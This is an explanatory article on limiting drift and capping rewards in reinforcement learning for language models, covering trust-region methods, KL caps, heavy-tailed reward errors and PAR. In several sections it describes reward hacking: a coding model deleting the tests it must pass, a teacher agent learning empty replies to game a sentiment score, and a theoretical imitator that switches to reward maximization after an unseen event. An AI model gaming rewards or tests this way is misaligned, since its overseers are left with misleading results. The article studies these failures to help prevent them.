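Larger comparisons provide more of the evidence against the ratio. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on AIME competition problems in five setups with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. GRPO collapsed in one of them. All methods measured change from the inference engine's probabilities, so the choice of reference does not explain the difference. On a mixture-of-experts model, DPPO even outperformed baselines with an extra safeguard that makes the training engine use the same experts as the inference engine.

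### Predicting the direction of an update

DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update points outwards. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, replaced this part in July 2026. They calculate whether raising the sampled token's probability would increase the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one. To first order, the change has the sign of

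(πₖ − μₖ) − Σ πᵢ(πᵢ − μᵢ)

where μ is the old distribution, π is the current one, and k is the sampled token. DPPO's test uses only the sign of the first term. The second term is needed because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token lowers others.

Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, and now have 0.12, 0.80 and 0.08. The first token has a positive advantage. Its ratio is 1.2 and the divergence is 0.39 nats, which is above a threshold of 0.15, so DPPO blocks any further rise. But the formula gives 0.02 − 0.22 = −0.20, which means a rise would reduce the divergence, so the predictive mask allows the update. The divergence would fall because much of the added probability would come from the second token, which has grown far too much.

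Zhou and colleagues compared their predictive masks with DPPO and GRPO on models of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. GRPO collapsed in both 30-billion-parameter settings, which used 8-bit numbers. DPPO and the predictive masks stayed stable, and the predictive masks reached higher accuracy.

The difference was much smaller in their analysis of individual tokens. They repeated one update 61 times, with new answers each time. On average, 1,435 tokens were outside the trust region, and the two rules disagreed about 82 of them. Divergence later increased for 34.2% of the disputed tokens that the predictive rule kept and 36.9% of those that DPPO's rule kept. The predictive rule did better in 38 of the 61 repetitions, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

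Even with the better rule, a third of the disputed updates it classified as safe were followed by more drift. The prediction covers the effect of one token's gradient, while the real update combines the gradients of the whole batch. Wang, He and colleagues identified the same problem in PPO, and a more accurate test for each token does not remove it.

### Projecting back into the region

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce an exact limit on each next-token distribution. If the KL divergence from the old distribution is within the limit, their method leaves the new one unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces it with the closest distribution that meets the limit:

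projected probability ∝ exp((η ln π_old + ln π_new)/(η + 1))

The program finds the value of η that puts the result on the boundary. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a divergence of 0.37 nats. With a limit of 0.13 nats, η is 1 and the odds of "yes" fall from 9:1 to their square root, 3:1, which gives a projected probability of 0.75.

Unlike a clip, the projection doesn't cut off the gradient at the limit. It is also practical to compute, because 5 to 10 tokens usually account for 99.999% of the probability and the program can ignore nearly all the others.

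However, the limit applies only to the distribution in the training objective. The model itself would still output 0.9, and the next batch of answers would come from that output. Becker and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the model towards the projection. The projection meets the limit exactly, but how close the model stays to the limit depends on how well the penalty works.

The researchers tested TROLL in five algorithms that normally use clipping and differ mainly in how they calculate and normalize advantages. The table gives the models' success rates on mathematics questions not used in training.

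| Algorithm | Qwen3 8B, clip | Qwen3 8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5 7B, clip | Qwen2.5 7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 33.1% | 38.9% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 9.3% | 39.0% |

The GSPO runs with a clip broke down during training, possibly because of unsuitable settings, so the other rows are better evidence. TROLL restricted about as many tokens as the clip did, so restricting more tokens doesn't explain its better results. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts models, where mismatch is most severe.

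### Dropping whole answers

Li, Liu and colleagues object to every method that masks single tokens. If one token in an answer has drifted too far, removing its gradient does not undo the drift, and the rest of the answer follows from a token that the current model might not have chosen. Their method, Trust Region Masking, discards the whole answer if the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any token. A variant uses the average divergence over the answer instead.

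In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics with different engines for inference and training. Both variants kept training stable. Ordinary clipping was less stable than reweighting the tokens by their ratios without a clip, so clipping can make training less stable in some conditions.

Discarding an answer doesn't bring the model closer to its old version either. The theorem applies only if every context the model could reach is within the limit, in which case the mask has nothing to discard. Removing answers doesn't make the theorem apply when a context exceeds the limit. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the mask as a test of the condition and a way to remove the most destructive gradients. They recommend checking that it accepts more than 70% of answers.

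The method also discards long answers more often. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the mask removes about 5% of answers with 500 tokens but 63% of those with 10,000. Li, Liu and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, later compared these approaches. Their own method, CPPO, masks single tokens but takes account of the text before them. It is stricter early in an answer, where a change affects more of what follows, and it limits the drift that can build up along the way. With a limit of 0.15 for one token and a budget of 0.015 per earlier token, an answer that has used 1.6 of its budget after 100 tokens may move by only 0.15 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 0.05 at the next one. (This leaves out the weights that relax the limit later in the answer.)

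The table gives each method's best average score on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 within the same number of training steps.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Qwen3 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ratio clip | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, worst token | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
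| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Masking by the worst token did worst on the largest model, a mixture-of-experts model that could write up to 16,000 tokens. The bias against long answers would explain this, but Mao and colleagues did not test it. Apart from that result, ratio clipping came last on both of the larger models.

CPPO used the same measure of divergence and the same basic threshold as DPPO, so its better performance comes from how it distributes the allowed divergence across an answer. When Mao and colleagues assigned the stricter and looser limits to random positions, performance fell. Replacing CPPO's hard mask with one that gradually weakens gradients made little difference.

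## Does a limit on total drift limit harm?

When small updates keep moving a model in one direction, its KL divergence from the starting model grows with the square of the distance. Suppose each update shifts a model's normally distributed rewards by 0.01 standard deviations, a divergence of 0.00005 nats. After 200 updates, the rewards have shifted by 2 standard deviations and the divergence from the starting model is 2 nats, although the divergences of the individual updates add up to only 0.01 nats. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in RLHF runs at OpenAI without a KL penalty.

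### Small steps in runs that went wrong

Small updates don't prevent over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true utility stalls or falls. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tracked drift per update and total drift while training Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Some runs had a KL penalty, and others had a bonus for high entropy, which needs no reference model. In the runs with a KL penalty, PPO's update rule kept each update small even when the penalty was too weak to prevent over-optimization.

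With the entropy bonus, the steps grew during training. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they grew even with a clipping range of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2, and the model still over-optimized. Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the model drifts and pulls it back towards the reference model, while an entropy bonus grows when the model's outputs become less probable, so nothing pulls it back.

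The safe amount of drift also differed between models. The models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, but at similar divergences the 2.8-billion-parameter model had badly over-optimized. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### Limits measured from the reference model

The simplest limit on total drift is a KL penalty with a fixed weight β. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty's strength relative to the reward can change during training. When they trained the language model Mixtral, the penalty no longer had much effect once the model reached a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning at all.

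Controllers that adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target reduce this problem, but the divergence can still overshoot. Cohen and colleagues instead built a hard cap into the network. The network takes a KL budget for the whole conversation as an input, and its design prevents the divergence from exceeding that budget.

A third approach limits the proxy reward. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies systems that combine several reward models, each of which stops being a useful guide past some threshold score. These thresholds shift when the reward models' scores are correlated. The method uses Lagrange multipliers to keep each score below its threshold, and can search for the thresholds during a single training run.

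In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a constrained version of PPO based on this work. This version held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the score from a stronger reward model kept changing. Many policies earn the same proxy reward, so the model's behaviour can change while that reward stays the same.

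### Where true utility peaks

A KL limit is useful if developers can predict where over-optimization begins. To avoid collecting many human ratings, Gao and colleagues studied this with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They called its score the gold reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labelled pairs.

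As optimization against a proxy continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Under the second formula, the peak is where ln d = a/b − 1. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats. If a/b were 10% larger, it would be at 33 nats, so a small error in estimating the constants can shift the predicted peak substantially. But the curve is flat near the peak, so a developer who allowed 33 nats when the true peak was at 20 would lose only about 4% of the best gold reward.

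Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. The gold reward depended only on the distance reached, though the penalty gave a higher proxy reward at the same distance. On this evidence, a penalty has no advantage over a cap that ends at the same distance. They warn, however, that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

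Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a cap that is safe for one would not suit the other. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, unlike the models that Çağatan and Akgün compared.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that learn directly from human preferences without training a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward.

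More preference data moves the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true reward, assuming that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds about ln(pM), extra drift can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data adds only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the useful budget.

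The experiments tested the effect of the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and did not train a new one.

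The initial rise in true reward isn't guaranteed either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. When a proxy is this poor, no choice of KL budget will make training on it worthwhile.

### What a KL limit permits

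Over-optimization curves show averages, which can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a coding model has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the tests it is supposed to pass. If training raises the chance to 1% and leaves the relative odds of all other answers unchanged, the KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The table applies the same formula to other increases.

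| Probability of the exploit after training | Times as likely as before | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.0004 nats |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 nats |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 nats |
| 18% | 180,000 | 2.0 nats |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats |

A density-ratio cap of 100 would stop at the first row. A KL cap would have to be 0.0004 nats to stop there too, which allows an average gain of only 0.03 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of answers gains about 2.7 standard deviations under the density-ratio cap.

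Even when a KL limit leaves room for an exploit, training makes the exploit more likely only if the reward favours it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy produces this exploit 1% of the time if its reward is about 4.6 higher than that of every other answer. A reward model with ordinary errors might never overrate an answer by that much, so the risk depends on the shape of the error distribution.

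### When reward errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, a KL limit can't bound the average proxy reward. For any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above that level.

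Their construction makes very high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose the reference model produces an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. Raising that probability to 10/t adds at least 10 to the average reward, and the KL divergence from the reference model falls as t grows.

| Minimum score of the favoured answers | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence |
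|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | One in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats |
| 10 million | One in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats |

With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, by contrast, raising the average by 10 costs at least 50 nats.

If true utility has a light tail, its average must return to the reference model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward can then be enormous while users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

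In this case, the model is no worse than the reference model, but this depends on true utility being light-tailed. If a few extreme disasters account for most of the possible harm, the same construction can be applied to harm instead of reward, so some policies very close to the reference model would have arbitrarily large expected harm. Training would produce them only if the reward favoured them.

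The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are both more likely to grow without limit under an ordinary KL penalty, which might still allow utility to rise. They are more pessimistic about a finite KL cap or a controller that keeps KL near a target. With a fixed KL budget, improving quality competes with exploiting reward errors, and exploits increase reward more when those errors have heavy tails.

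In the previous example, if a model already uses exploits scoring 1,000 in 1% of its answers, replacing them with exploits scoring 10,000 adds 90 to the average reward and increases drift by about 0.07 nats. Using the same drift to improve quality would raise the average by at most 0.37, if quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest proxy reward would therefore give up quality to make its exploits more extreme. Kwa and colleagues present this argument as a toy model and claim only that utility is likely to be near the reference level.

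### When errors have light tails

Results are much better if the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if utility also has a light tail but no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without bound. For example, if utility and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, half of any increase in proxy reward comes from utility. With a KL limit of 2 nats, the policy that maximizes proxy reward gains 2.8 in proxy reward and 1.4 in utility. Further drift adds error but never lowers utility.

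To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models: Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. For random text, Starling's scores were ambiguous, while the Pythia-based model's scores looked normal.

Sampling rarely finds extreme errors, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but that sequence was extremely unlikely under the Llama model. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of drift and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

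These measurements are puzzling, because light-tailed and independent errors should not produce the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on utility. In their example, a proxy is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers, so selecting for high scores eventually brings no gain in average utility.

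Heavy tails can also appear when a model is trained to exploit a reward model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* describes a test in which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model searched for token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrated. With a KL penalty, the rewards had a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The reward model received raw token numbers without the prompt, which gave the attacking model more freedom than it would have in ordinary RLHF. Still, the test shows that a reward distribution that looks normal before training may not stay normal.

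Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding the reward or transforming it to have a light tail (see the next section). They also suggest designing reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value.

### When the reference model is an imitation

Even a perfect limit on drift is only as safe as the model it measures drift from. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and developers may trust the people who wrote it more than the imitation. Suppose these people never delete a backup without asking, but the reference model does so 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the reference model is only 0.01 nats. A trained model that does so 10% of the time is 0.14 nats from the reference model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it does something they never do.

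Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that two short steps can't add up to a long one. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't obey this rule. A model that stays close to an imitation of people therefore may not be close to the people themselves, even if the imitation is.

They then argue that the gap is largest in new situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any such program, there is another that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then switches to maximizing reward. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first program's weight. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so more data doesn't reduce this fraction.

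A trained agent can wait for the event and then behave as the second program does. Its total drift is at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats, however long it continues. Over 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.0014 nats per token. More training data makes it harder to find simple events that have never happened, but the proof shows that this protection grows extremely slowly.

No language model is an ideal imitator, and the theorem assumes that a simple program can find a nearly reward-maximizing policy. The theorem also shows only that the agent could make such a switch while staying within the limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to see whether a real model would behave similarly.

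### The silent teacher

In the experiment, Mixtral played a student and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when a small sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation had a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the conversation contained several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so further empty replies added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used almost all of the limit on the same strategy but could not make every reply empty.

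GPT-3.5 compared the teacher's behaviour in pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Share judged better |
|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% |
| Untrained Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% |

The cap held exactly in every run, but the teacher still got worse. A tighter cap reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With the same total budget, silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more common at 20. The longer conversations were allowed less drift per token on average, so a per-token limit would have given a false impression of safety.

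These budgets are not especially tight. Ten nats is about as far as choosing the best of 60,000 conversations would move a model, and 20 nats corresponds to choosing the best of more than a billion. But 10 nats is realistic for RLHF, since the ordinary summarization model that Xu and colleagues trained with a KL penalty ended at 9.2 nats. The experiment used a reward that nobody would want a teacher to maximize, so the result is stronger evidence about what a cap allows than about how often RLHF goes wrong.

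### Which measure of drift to limit

According to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), most practical systems still use the KL divergence described here. The table compares KL divergence with other measures when the earlier yes-or-no model becomes more confident and when a rare exploit becomes common.

| Measure | "Yes" rises from 50% to 90% | Exploit rises from one in a million to 1% |
|---|---|---|
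| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence | 0.37 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.49 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Logarithm of the largest density ratio | 0.59 nats | 9.2 nats |

The exploit is the smaller change when measured by total variation or KL divergence, but much the larger by the other two measures. Total variation does worst because it counts a shift of probability to any answer equally, however rare that answer was. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a cap on total variation, the best policy makes an action more likely only if it maximizes the expected reward. This holds even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. A total variation cap of 0.05 can permit a 5% chance of something the reference model would never do, while any finite KL cap rules out such behavior.

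Total variation is a weak limit on harm, since DPPO's usual threshold of 0.15 would let a token's probability rise from one in a million to 15%. It is well suited to limiting a single update, so this weakness doesn't contradict DPPO's good results.

Rényi divergence is a family of measures that give more weight to large probability ratios as their order increases. At order 2, the formula is

ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x)

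As the order approaches 1, the measure becomes KL divergence. As the order grows without limit, the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which a density-ratio cap restricts.

A cap of D nats at order 2 limits the change in the average of any quantity to s√(e^D − 1), where s is the quantity's standard deviation under the reference model. In the heavy-tailed example, s is about 0.87 for reward, so a cap of 0.15 nats limits the rise in average reward to about 0.35. A KL cap of the same size sets no limit on the rise. The bound at order 2 also applies to harm if harm has a finite standard deviation under the reference model.

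*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives the best policy under a Rényi cap. At order 2, this policy drops answers below a reward threshold and multiplies each remaining answer's probability by a factor proportional to how far its reward exceeds the threshold. An answer 100 above the threshold gets ten times the multiplier of one 10 above it, whereas under the exponential formula for KL the ratio would be e^(90/β). At very high orders, every answer above the threshold gets the same multiplier, as in a quantilizer.

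The paper's experiments used penalties instead of caps. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which exaggerates extreme scores but keeps their order. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. The attack on the 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a similar result.

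However, the penalty weight was 1 throughout. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same weight produces a stronger penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from limiting movement more rather than measuring it better.

### Limits based on what the data covers

A stricter measure doesn't solve the problem of an untrustworthy reference model. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and 0, the pessimistic probability is 0, and any finite KL cap rules the action out.

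These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the set of plausible models includes the true one, an agent's KL divergence from the people is never greater than its divergence from the pessimistic imitator, so a cap on its divergence from the imitator also caps its divergence from the people.

The drawback is that the system sometimes has to stop and ask for help, although the theory shows that these requests become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also accept that keeping a system strictly close to human behaviour would limit what it could achieve if it were more capable than people.

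Dai and colleagues tested a more practical restriction, aimed at errors in the reward model. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training answers. If a token has no support in those answers, training gives it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their normal value, however far they take the model from the reference model.

Dai and colleagues tested whether support identifies reliable scores by comparing the proxy's preferences with those of an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. In their training runs, the gold reward of a 7-billion-parameter model limited in this way kept rising at KL distances where models with KL penalties had already begun to over-optimize.

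Distance from the reference model was thus a poor guide to where the proxy failed. But even on supported answers, the proxy disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time, and a limit based on support doesn't correct those errors. New prompts are also a problem, because the reward model's data may contain no suitable answer to them.

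## Does capping the reward stop its exploitation?

Reward clipping limits the score rather than the model, so a wildly overrated answer counts for no more than a very good one. It doesn't stop exploits that score within the allowed range, and it can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Clipping scores in Atari games

Capping rewards became common with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games using the same training settings for every game. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger updates, so no single step size suited all the games. DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

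*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that agents trained on clipped rewards maximize how often they score instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet and a ghost both counted as 1, and the agent showed no preference for ghosts.

Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone. DQN's network learns to predict the total future reward of each action, and Pop-Art rescales the targets for those predictions:

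normalized target = (target − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. Whenever they change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. If μ stays at 0 and σ rises from 1 to 10, an output of 5 becomes 0.5, and both stand for 5 points.

Pop-Art uses each new target to update its running mean μ and standard deviation σ before updating the rest of the network. A normalized target therefore can't exceed √((1−b)/b), where b is the weight of the newest target in the running estimates. With b = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, however large the reward. Like clipping, this limits the size of the signal, but a ghost in Pac-Man is still worth more than a pellet.

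With Pop-Art, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games, but much worse in some of the others. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership and advance quickly, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents planned only about a dozen seconds ahead. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

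Clipping also kept a small advantage when a single agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the agent's median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without PopArt, the median was about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped ones.

Normalization doesn't solve every problem with reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art, a normalization method, on a simple game called Catch. When rewards were 1,000 times their usual size, the agent scored 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without it. When rewards were a thousandth of their usual size, the agent played about as badly as a random one, with or without Pop-Art.

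### When clipping reverses a preference

A ceiling of 1 reverses the order of the first two outcomes below, as in the earlier example of clipping bias. The other two outcomes are losses, such as those from a coding agent that makes a formatting mistake half the time and another that deletes a database once in a hundred tasks.

| Outcome | Average reward | Average after clipping to between −1 and 1 |
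|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −1 with probability 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1,000 with probability 0.01 | −10 | −0.01 |

After clipping, the agent that deletes databases looks 50 times better than the one that makes formatting mistakes. A floor gives large losses too little weight in training, which favors reckless agents, and a ceiling does the same to large gains, which favors overly cautious ones. A developer who worries about rare disasters can clip only the gains, but then needs another protection, such as normalization, against very large updates.

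The reversal is useful if the large reward is a mistake. If the answer that scores 10 is worth only 1, its true average is 0.5, and the clipped ranking is correct. The training program can't distinguish a mistaken reward from a deserved one, so a ceiling helps only if scores above it are more often errors than real achievements.

### Why extreme errors stop paying

A KL limit can't bound the average reward when the reward has a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this. In the earlier example, a policy produced answers scoring at least 1,000 in 1% of cases, which added 10 to the average reward and used 0.15 nats of KL divergence. If the reward is capped at 10, the same change adds less than 0.1. Using the 0.15 nats to improve ordinary quality instead would add about 0.55, if that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the rare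 exploit is no longer the better use of the divergence.

Wahi's bound on the effect of drift, M√(D/2), where D measures the drift, also applies to any reward with a range of width M. With M = 10 and D = 0.0002, drift can add at most 0.1 to the average reward. As the drift approaches zero, so does the possible gain, whatever errors the reward contains.

The bound has to apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues also consider training that maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, minus a KL penalty. A few answers with enormous scores could then raise the average to where the function is almost flat, while the policy drifts very little from the reference model. The policies that score best on this objective would be hardly more useful than the reference model.

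### Turning scores into preferences

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested bounded rewards on a language model. With ordinary PPO, answers got worse once the proxy reward passed about 6. Capping the reward at 5 reduced the problem, and so did raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

Such tests led to two design principles. The first is that the reward should be bounded. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and large rewards make its predictions and the advantages calculated from them unstable. The second is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, because raising low scores is safer than pushing high ones higher.

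Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), follows both principles. If r is an answer's score and r_ref is the score of the reference model's answer to the same prompt, training uses the reward

1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

This is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest where the two scores are equal. Because of how developers usually fit reward models, PAR's reward is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. Fu and colleagues averaged over ten reference answers by default. Using one worked about as well, but using none gave much worse results.

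The experiment compared PAR with unmodified PPO and seven other methods, using a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers against those of the starting model, which scores 50% by definition. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, both after one pass through the training prompts and for the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

| Method | Change to the reward | End of training | Best checkpoint |
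|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clip | Limited to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Meanstd | Normalized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Minmax | Rescaled by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| LSC | Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| WARM | Scores from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
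| PAR | Sigmoid, centred on reference scores | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The other two methods changed how the reward model was trained. Both ended at 0% after reaching about 69% at their best.

PAR's advantage was that its model stayed good as training continued, so a developer would not have to stop at the right moment. The model was no better than those the other methods produced at their peak. Fu and colleagues report a benchmark lead of at least 5 percentage points for PAR, but in their results it finished 3.8 points ahead of Minmax, or 4.4 without the length correction. During a second pass of training, Minmax and WARM deteriorated but PAR did not. Fu and colleagues still consider exploitation unavoidable if training continues for long enough.

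The Clip method's failure isn't evidence against fixed ceilings, because its limits moved with the scores. If the mean score rises from 2 to 8 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the ceiling rises from 3 to 9, so a model that exploits the reward gradually can raise its own ceiling. The fixed ceiling of 5 avoided this problem, but it worked because it was below the point where this reward model failed, and another reward model would need a different ceiling.

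### A hard ceiling or a gradual one

The sigmoid doesn't require choosing an exact ceiling. The table compares it with a hard ceiling of 2 on the centred score, r − r_ref. The slope is how much the reward rises for a small rise in the score, relative to its value at 0.

| Centred score | Reward with hard ceiling | Slope | PAR reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.73 | 79% |
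| 1.9 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.87 | 45% |
| 2.1 | 2 | 0% | 0.89 | 39% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0.98 | 7% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 0.99995 | 0.02% |

The sigmoid weakens the incentive to exploit the reward well before the hard ceiling does, but never removes it. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to a preference of about 0.8, after which the real win rate fell suddenly. That preference corresponds to a centred score of 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, so PAR slows the model's move into the unreliable region but does not block it.

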